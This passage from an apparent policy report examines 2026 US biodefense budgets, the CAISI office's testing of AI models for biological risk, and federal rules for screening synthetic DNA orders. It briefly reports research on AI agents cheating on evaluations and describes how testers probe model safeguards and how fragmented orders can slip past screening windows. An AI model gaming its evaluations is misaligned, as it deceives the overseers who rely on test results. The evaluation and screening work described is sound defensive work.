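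The Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), a coalition of drug companies and laboratories, asked Congress for far more: $1.4 billion for BARDA, $1 billion for BioShield and $1.588 billion for the stockpile. Its members could sell products to these programs, so its figures are not a neutral measure of need.

In April 2026, ASPR published a request for a flat stockpile budget. Its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July, estimates the needs of several agencies through fiscal year 2029 and says that the stockpile's budget has not kept pace with those needs. ASPR warns that the estimate doesn't replace the president's request.

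### The administration's reasons

The administration's main argument for the ASPR cuts was that states should take more responsibility. ASPR said it would remove "Federal-State redundancies in preparedness and response," citing Executive Order 14239, which concerns state and local preparedness. It cited the same order to justify cutting the National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to disasters, by $12 million. The budget would also end the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 volunteers that costs $6.2 million a year.

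Handing work to the states could save money where a state already does the same job. That argument applies less well to hospital preparedness if the state programs depend on the federal money. Diseases also cross state lines, so a state that prepares badly can put its neighbors at risk.

The administration argued that smaller budgets would still cover the most important countermeasures. ASPR said that BARDA and BioShield would support the highest-priority countermeasures against all 17 threats that the Department of Homeland Security has identified. But even if it covers all 17 threats, a program with less money might buy fewer doses of each product, or drop a second drug that would be needed if the first one failed.

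The third reason was the drug supply chain. In August 2025, President Trump had ordered ASPR to fill the ingredients reserve, and ASPR reported that the first part was operating by late December. The administration wanted to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and bring manufacturing jobs back to the United States.

The cuts also fit the wider plan in the 2027 request, which proposed a $1.5 trillion defense budget and a 10 percent cut to other spending that Congress sets each year. The request protected some technologies, including AI and quantum computing. Some biodefense money goes through the Pentagon, so total biodefense spending won't necessarily fall as much as the health agencies' budgets. But a larger defense budget might not include more money for biological threats, and Harvard found that the request would cut the Pentagon's basic research by 9 percent.

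Supporters of the administration say that it inherited the problem. In *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, accuses the Biden administration of underfunding and mismanaging preparedness. He also points to the supply chain order and to Trump's choice of an experienced biodefense official for a key post. He may be right that preparedness was already underfunded, but that would be a reason to increase BARDA's budget, and the request would cut it by almost a third.

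### Total spending on biodefense

The most useful attempt to add up the biodefense spending scattered across the federal budget is the *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), an online data tool from the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington. Regan (2023), in *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown*, says the tool is meant to make the total transparent.

The council later published two analyses of the Trump budgets. One showed that biodefense spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in 2025, with further cuts proposed. In the other, the council concluded that the funding in the latest request did not match the administration's statements on biosecurity. Both findings appear in "Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise", an August 2026 *Washington Post* report published in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

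A slight decline in spending was to be expected, since Congress had carried the 2024 appropriations levels into 2025. Total spending is a poor measure of what the cuts did because it doesn't show how many people CDC lost.

The method has two weaknesses. The first is that the analyst has to decide what counts as biodefense. A hospital preparedness grant helps with a hurricane as well as an anthrax attack, and the analyst must count all of it, none of it or some share. In ASPR's 2027 request, for example, an analyst who went by the names of budget lines would record a $317 million increase for "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense," although nearly all the money would go toward buying and storing drug ingredients.

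The second weakness is that the administration has been rearranging the budget. The council complained that cuts and reorganizations were "clouding budgetary transparency" as well as eliminating important programs. When salaries move from BARDA to a management line, comparing years requires an adjustment like the one ASPR made. Such moves could account for small changes in the total, so the direction of the council's finding is more reliable than its exact size.

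The White House disputed that it was neglecting the problem. An official told the *Post* that its commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and pointed to the AI Action Plan.

### How enacted money can fail to reach a program

An appropriation allows an agency to sign contracts and award grants, and the agency must normally commit most of the money before a deadline. Several things can go wrong between the appropriation and that commitment.

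Congress finished the 2026 health bill in early February, so the 45-day deadline for operating plans would have fallen around 20 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year. An agency can spend under temporary funding laws before then, but it may hesitate to start a long contract without knowing its budget. Its contract specialists then have less time to commit a full year's money.

The White House can also hold money back, as it did in the spending freeze of early 2025. It can also use a "pocket rescission," in which the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the year that it expires before Congress has to respond. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrats on the two appropriations committees, consider pocket rescissions a violation of the Impoundment Control Act, according to the law firm Akin's article *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations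 Endgame* (2026). They are expected to seek limits on the practice in the final 2027 bills.

An agency may also have too few people to award the money, a particular risk at NIH after it laid off many contracting and program staff. The Congressional Research Service warned that grant terminations, frozen funds and staff losses could affect how agencies used their 2026 money, and suggested that Congress look into the effects.

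Congress funded the government at 2024 levels in 2025, yet the White House budget office estimated that research and development spending would fall by 5 percent, from $202.3 billion to $192.2 billion. The Congressional Research Service could not determine why. The 2024 figure might include money left over from earlier years, or agencies might have moved funds from research to other work paid for by the same accounts. Cancellations of unspent money could also explain part of the drop. The figures cover the whole government and the Defense Department dominates them, so they are weak evidence about any particular biosecurity program.

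GAO and the agencies' inspectors general are supposed to catch unlawful withholding of funds. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, notes that the administration has fired many inspectors general and calls the firings illegal. GAO reports to Congress, so its audits don't depend on the inspectors general. But an audit usually comes after an agency has withheld the money, and its findings don't give a laboratory the funds to pay its technicians.

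The Senate's proposed 2027 health bill suggests that Republican appropriators are worried about slow payments too. In its statement, the committee tells agencies to award grants on time and to publish a monthly list of the funding opportunities they expect to announce over the next six months. Agencies would also have to list every continuing grant whose next payment was more than 14 days late and explain the delay. A continuing grant is one the agency has already approved for several years, so a late payment can leave researchers without salaries in the middle of a project.

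These instructions don't prove that any particular health-security grant was late, and the statement accompanies a bill that Congress hasn't passed. Reports of late payments would let legislators see a delay within weeks, before the fiscal year ended and the money expired, but they wouldn't release the money.

The Senate bill for the State Department is stricter. It would require the department to provide at least the amounts listed in the committee's tables, according to *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, from the health policy research organization KFF. That would put the detailed amounts into law, so officials could not quietly spend less on one program and more on another.

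### Where the 2027 budget stands

Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a regular budget. President Trump had signed a temporary law on 2 September that funds the government until 11 December. At the end of November, none of the twelve annual spending bills had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The House had passed three and the Senate none.

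The proposed cuts for 2027 have not taken effect. Agencies are operating largely at 2026 funding levels, so ASPR's budget is about 11 percent larger than the administration requested.

The Senate's bills would reject many of the cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health and State Department bills on 16 November. The health bill would give NIH $49 billion, according to figures from the subcommittee chair's office reported in WWNR's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*. That is $8 billion more than the administration requested, but the real difference may be smaller because such announcements sometimes include money from outside the annual budget.

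For global health programs at the State Department, the Senate committee proposed $9.7 billion, 3 percent more than in 2026, while the House bill has $8.8 billion. KFF reports that the whole increase would go to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Senate committee would also keep money for Gavi and for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which supports vaccine development. These programs could help contain an outbreak abroad, but they don't pay for diplomacy on the Biological Weapons Convention, so the increase is little evidence of the State Department's ability to work on the treaty.

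Congress is unlikely to finish the bills by the deadline. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said that nobody was talking about completing them and that he expected another temporary law to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). CBS News also described another temporary law as apparently inevitable in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

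The dispute is mostly about military spending rather than biosecurity. Some Democrats want any new law to restrict spending on the war with Iran, while the White House wants extra money for missile defense and submarines. If Congress passes nothing, funding will lapse on 12 December, for the third time in 2026.

The length of the extension could affect the final budget. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. Murray has argued for a short extension into January, and DeLauro for one until February. The White House budget office sent Congress a list of adjustments for an extension through 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). With any of these end dates, the new Democratic majorities would write the final bills, but the bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

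Until Congress decides on funding, a stopgap bill would probably keep the Hospital Preparedness Program at its 2026 rate of $240 million a year. By the time Congress decides, the administration's budget request for 2028 will be due or already late.

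## Testing AI models for biological risk

The administration's 2027 budget request would shrink BARDA by almost a third but more than double funding for CAISI, the small NIST office that tests AI models, from the $10 million Congress gave it for 2026 to $27 million. The budget cuts therefore do little to explain CAISI's problems. In 2026 it lost two directors within four months, and the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its test results.

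### How a government test works

Government testers need access to a model to test it for biological risk, and American developers grant that access voluntarily. Ideally, the testers get the model weeks before release, in a version without the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. With the safeguards in place, a low score might only mean that the model refused to answer. Testers can check the safeguards separately by trying to get the public version to help with dangerous requests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's closest counterpart, covers chemical and biological misuse as well as the effectiveness of safeguards.

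The testers then give the model tasks such as answering questions about published biology, finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, or using software to design a piece of DNA. Specialists attempt the same tasks to provide a human score for comparison. A model's first score is often misleadingly low because its performance depends on the prompts and tools around it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that testers must experiment to find the best setup. They must also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, in case it reached an answer by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

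It is harder to judge uplift, meaning how much further someone gets with the model than without it. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about growing viruses, and specialists average 40. The government still wouldn't know whether a novice with the model could do more than a novice with a search engine and textbooks. Finding out takes a laboratory trial with real people. In one such trial in 2025, language models did not give novices the expected uplift. SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may give better advice, so the result may not apply to them.

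Laboratory trials are slow and companies release models every few months, so testers often have to judge from scores on written tests whether they can rule out a danger. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Evaluations could not rule out that the model might advise novices on producing biological weapons, which led to extra safeguards, though they did not show that a novice could succeed.

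Finally, the testers report to the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or release the model as planned. The government may also publish a summary, usually without details that would help an attacker. A public report lets other scientists check the method, but the developer can act on the findings without one.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to carry out duties assigned by Biden's AI order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, with three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread safe practices, and to support institutions and coordination in the field. She also planned a network of similar institutes in other countries, according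 to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That autumn it used this access to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart. The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which the company released on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Their joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The institutes published their methods alongside their findings.

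The Commerce Department kept the institute open after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that commercial AI would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and described the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

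Biology is more prominent in the new mission than in the old one.

| Subject | Strategic vision, May 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry test and secure commercial AI |
| Biology | Not named in the three goals | Named as a priority, with cybersecurity and chemical weapons |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
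| Foreign AI | Cooperation with other countries' safety institutes | Tests of adversaries' models for backdoors and hidden influence |
| International role | A global scientific network | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation |

Lutnick dropped safety as the organizing idea, along with the emphasis on a global network. He kept the voluntary agreements, the testing and the office's place in NIST. He added work on foreign systems and American competitiveness, and he told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

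The word "demonstrable" in Lutnick's statement could be a problem for biology. The National Academies committee wanted testers to watch for new data sets that might make dangerous tools possible, before anyone could demonstrate such a tool. Lutnick did not forbid that, but an official with a small budget could reasonably read his instruction as a reason to postpone it. The statement also limits CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations, so it would need other agencies for tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop its biological tests with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy.

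Chris MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. For biology, this was a fair reading in June 2025. The AI Action Plan renewed the biology assignment a month later, but its recommendations did not legally bind CAISI.

### What CAISI has published

Much of CAISI's best-known published work since the renaming concerns Chinese models. It released an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). CAISI reported security weaknesses in the first evaluation. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. NIST's page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also features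 research on how AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, cheat on evaluations.

CAISI's cyber work is harder to separate from its general testing because much of it happens under company agreements. In 2026, CAISI appears to have tested a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities days before the company took it offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

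The office has published much less on biology. As of late November 2026, its NIST page still listed biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the office would test for, but showed no biological results. The o1 report, published before the office was renamed, remains the clearest public example of its work on the subject.

This doesn't prove that biological testing stopped. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was continuing to test frontier models, the most capable ones, as it had since the Biden administration. A tester who found that a model gave good advice on growing a dangerous virus would also have a strong reason not to publish the exchange, so a lack of published results is weaker evidence in biology than in most fields. But without published results, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how many biological tests CAISI runs or how good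 they are.

### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government. The loan predates both CAISI's new name and the AI Action Plan, according to the Institute for Progress. The fund approved it for work that included assessing AI models' dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could serve both helpful and harmful purposes.

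The loan covered only 2025 and 2026. Unless CAISI has some of it left, its budget fell by about a third when the new fiscal year began in October. CAISI could get the requested $27 million only once a full-year 2027 budget passes. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI's allocation was $10 million a year.

The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, a CAISI budget of $15 million would pay for about 43 people and one of $10 million for about 29, with nothing left for computing or outside experts. These people would have to cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, foreign models and standards.

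CAISI's strength is the quality of its staff. In mid-2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend. Transformer reported that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The Associated Press later reported that some staff had left, but not how many. Replacing them is difficult because specialists can earn far more at the companies whose models CAISI tests. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources."

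Transformer reported that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one eighth of UK AISI's. The two comparisons roughly agree if Transformer counted the loan and the Associated Press did not, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States would spend about $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does.

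The funding gap between the American and British institutes predates the 2025 cuts. The American institute had only $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while the British one started with £100 million. A larger budget does not guarantee better biological tests, but the British institute's results are more visible. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none in the safety documents published with their main 2026 models. CAISI may have reported problems privately without being credited.

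The Institute for Progress estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year. This version could run core tests on new American and foreign models, including tests for chemical and biological risks, but would have to leave many of its other assignments undone. A version able to carry out everything in the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million, with the largest share, $24.6 million, going to building evaluations and standards. The administration's request is close to the lower estimate.

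The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a bigger plan, called "CAISI+," which would cost at least $155 million to set up and between $67 million and $155 million a year to run. Part of the setup money would go to a highly secure computing center, because some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and storing them makes a government a target for thieves. Both plans come from groups that want a larger CAISI, but even the lowest of their estimates is far above $10 million.

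### Directors, agreements and the publishing stop

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over (Mullick 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*) and was still doing both jobs in November.

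By May CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. That month the Commerce Department removed the section describing the agreements from its website without explanation. The removal left the public with less information about which companies had promised access and on what terms, though it did not by itself cancel the agreements.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. He told the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered." Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according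 to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The order's classified measurements cover cyberattacks but not biology, so a model that was weak at hacking but strong in virology might never count as "covered." The omission leaves CAISI with the main public assignment for testing the biological risks of commercial models, but biological testing gets none of the authority or staff that the order provides for cyber testing.

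A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI and had told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, where possible, publish it. His main example was CAISI's public assessments of DeepSeek, which he said helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

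CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, appeared after the reported order, so the order did not stop all publication. This would be consistent with an exception for Chinese models, although no official has announced one. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. By then, OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### A new name and a move toward the White House

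In late September, Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The wording on biology in its mission stayed the same apart from the new term.

A voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September matters more for biological testing. It leaves the testing to the companies, which agreed to monitor their own models, hire outside assessors and set up independent board committees to receive the audits. The accord names biosecurity and chemical threats among the dangers that need safeguards, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The Associated Press reported in November that the administration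 had not said how it would monitor compliance.

In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its charter gives it 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, including on biosecurity, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its recommendations are therefore due around the beginning of February 2027.

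The administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to the technology news site The Information, whose report is summarized in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

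On 19 November the administration announced that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross, one of the arrangement's two managers, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. This left the center with an acting director who had another full-time job and informal contact with a White House office whose leadership was changing.

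### Bills to put the center into law

Lutnick renamed the center by announcement, and a future secretary could close it the same way, because no statute requires it to exist. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require the center by law. The House Science Committee unanimously advanced the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year and commission a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. That authorization would only cap what Congress may later appropriate, so the bill alone would not fund any testing.

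Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, believes the center needs closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact figure. Transformer also attributes the lower number to a House rule that limits how much new money a bill may authorize. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum.

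A broader draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would have the center license private auditors and require companies to hire one, though not to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also limit state AI laws, a provision most Democrats opposed.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a stricter bill on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and the reviews would cover help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Companies would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, though they could release a model if the government missed its deadline. The bill would close the biological gap in Trump's June order. It would also give the main role to the NSA, which specializes in codes and computers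 and would probably need biologists from elsewhere.

Each bill expires if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Lawmakers can reintroduce them, and Lofgren's comments suggest the new Democratic majority might be willing to authorize more money.

### Better focused, or sidelined

Supporters of the 2025 changes can point to clearer priorities. The center's few dozen staff cannot study every harm from AI, and Lutnick told them to concentrate on three dangers that could kill many people or damage vital systems. The NSA can run classified cyber tests that NIST was never equipped to do. Some people argue that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, and the administration asked Congress for a large funding increase.

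The argument that CAISI has been sidelined rests mostly on government decisions that its findings should have influenced. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer concluded that CAISI played only a peripheral role in these decisions. Fall received a briefing on the technical capabilities of the Anthropic models, but senior White House officials and the treasury secretary had more influence over the outcome. No company or agency has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

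Critics also told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. In the full version of the story, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if companies test their own models and hire outside evaluators. Companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. Government testers don't depend on the companies for income, but under voluntary agreements they still depend on them for access.

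The critics have the better argument about influence, but their evidence is less relevant to the quality of CAISI's biological work, because the disputes of 2026 were mainly about hacking. A biological tester can warn a developer that a model's safeguards are failing without taking part in debates over export controls, but it needs biologists and enough money to build new tests as models become too capable for the old ones. A priority list provides neither, and each assessment of a Chinese model takes staff time from the same small office.

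The center's biological testing is best classified as weakened by lost resources. Its written mission still includes biosecurity, and Congress still funds it, but it has lost leaders and staff, and the loan that supplied a third of its budget has ended. Most of the shortfall predates the 2025 cuts, since Congress has never appropriated more than $10 million a year for the office. Publication is a separate case because, if the June reports are accurate, the administration chose to suspend it while the center still had the staff and money. No text of that order is public, so the suspension can't yet be classified as a written decision.

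## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets a chatbot's advice on making a dangerous organism still has to build it, which often starts with ordering custom DNA. On 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, the White House issued new rules for screening those orders, which are stricter than the 2024 framework they replaced. The delay came from a decision to rewrite the policy, and staff or budget cuts were at most a secondary cause. Cuts may matter more from now on, because NIST must do most of the new work and has no assured funding for it.

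### What happens to an order

A customer uploads a sequence as text, in the four letters of DNA, and the supplier screens it before making and shipping the molecule. The screening software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, one window of fixed length at a time. For a gene 1,500 nucleotides (letters) long and a window of 200, it can check letters 1 to 200, then letters 2 to 201, and so on to the end. It flags the order if any stretch matches a sequence of concern, meaning DNA or RNA linked to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin.

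A match proves little by itself, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. Someone at the company that received the order therefore looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA. A known virology laboratory with a plausible project will probably get its order, but a new customer who can't name an institution or explain the purpose should be refused.

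If the supplier still has doubts, it can refuse the order and alert the authorities. A compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) directs makers of DNA synthesis machines to an FBI hotline for suspicious customers and to the Commerce Department for suspected export violations. It also tells them to keep records of flagged orders and of their dealings with customers for at least three years. If a dangerous organism later turned up, investigators could use these records to look for whoever ordered its parts.

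Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. Many suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system." Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, which may then go to a supplier that doesn't screen.

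Software that looks for known threats can also miss unfamiliar ones. In October 2025, *Science* published a study in which some proteins that AI had redesigned got past screening software, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers ran the tests on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared. The study is a better reason to fund regular updates than to lose hope in screening, because the companies could repair the flaw once somebody had looked for it.

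### The 2024 framework

In 2023 HHS issued voluntary guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which recommended that suppliers check their customers and screen orders for sequences from regulated organisms and toxins. It also recommended extending the screening, as knowledge and methods improved, to every sequence known to make an organism or toxin harmful.

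The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) added an incentive for companies to screen on 29 April 2024, when it released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under Biden's AI order. OSTP could not require private companies to screen, but federal agencies could set conditions on their grants. Anyone spending federal life science money on synthetic DNA or RNA would have to buy it from a supplier that followed the framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Customers*, the condition covered every type of synthetic nucleic acid, up to the complete genomes of organisms.

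The government relied on suppliers to attest that they complied. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that suppliers could choose commercial, open-source or in-house software, and were to apply NIST's standards where these existed. They could also exempt sequences that met the definition of concern but posed no known risk.

The framework also covered benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. Manufacturers had to check that a buyer's institution would restrict the machine to legitimate users, and they had to track machines that changed hands. They could sell the machines' special chemicals only to legitimate customers, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security guidance.

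OSTP phased in these duties. Funding agencies were to apply the condition from 26 October 2024. The first requirements for purchases took effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

Stricter rules were due to take effect on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would have to look for sequences that make an organism harmful, even if the organism was on no government list, and shorten the screening window from 200 nucleotides to 50. Makers of benchtop machines would also have to start screening sequences that month, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*.

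The shorter window makes it harder to hide a dangerous gene by ordering it in fragments. If suppliers checked only pieces of 200 nucleotides or more, a customer could obtain the 1,500-nucleotide gene in eight unchecked pieces. With a limit of 50, the customer would need at least 31 pieces and would have to join them correctly in the laboratory.

### Executive Order 14292 and the missed deadline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, on 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first purchasing requirements took effect. Much of the order concerns risky pathogen experiments, and it halts federal funding for some of them. Trump also gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the screening framework. He told agencies that fund life science research to ensure that their money went only to suppliers that followed the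 updated version, and called for the policy to be reviewed at least every four years.

Under the order, grant recipients who broke the rules could also lose their current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, penalties that OSTP later wrote into the new policy. For research without federal money, Trump asked for a strategy within 180 days that would include screening, along with proposed legislation if the government lacked the authority to act.

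Outside groups mostly offered advice on the rewrite. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a network of scientists and companies, argued for regular updates to the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged Congress in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to put the requirement into law, because "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening.

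OSTP missed the August 2025 deadline. The loss of White House biosecurity staff may have slowed the work, but nobody has shown that it caused the delay. The administration had endorsed enforceable screening in its AI Action Plan only days before the deadline.

### What grantees had to do in the gap

Accounts of the old framework's status after May 2025 conflict. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the administration "nixed" it. But Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, an article for lawyers published on 2 October 2026, treats the stricter stage due on 13 October as still coming. Ram complains that the government has not issued the promised guidance for that stage.

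The official documents support Ram. Trump ordered the framework revised or replaced but did not withdraw it in the meantime. In the same order he suspended funding for some pathogen experiments until a new policy was ready, so he could have suspended the screening requirement in the same way. In a notice at the top of ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS wrote that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework and that the page would change once a new one was available, but it did not release anyone from the old requirements.

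The framework therefore remained nominally in force until November 2026, but it had little practical effect. Funding agencies had instructions to enforce an updated version that did not yet exist, and HHS's page described the old requirements in the past tense. In 2026, Gammack still called the system an honor system, and *Science* described the new policy as the first to make such purchasing compulsory. That description seems inconsistent with the 2024 text, but it is consistent with a requirement that had affected hardly anyone.

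A grantee's duties during the gap probably depended on its award. If an agency had written the framework into the grant's terms, the grantee still had to buy from suppliers that attested to screening. Without such a term, it had only federal guidance to follow and little reason to expect a compliance check. A California law separately set requirements for the California State University system, and the University of California had issued guidance after the law passed.

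The screening program became largely inactive in this period because the government decided to replace the framework without confirming that the old rules still applied in the meantime. Under the definitions used here, the program was not weakened by lost resources, and it does not quite fit "ended by policy" because no written decision withdrew it.

### The replacement

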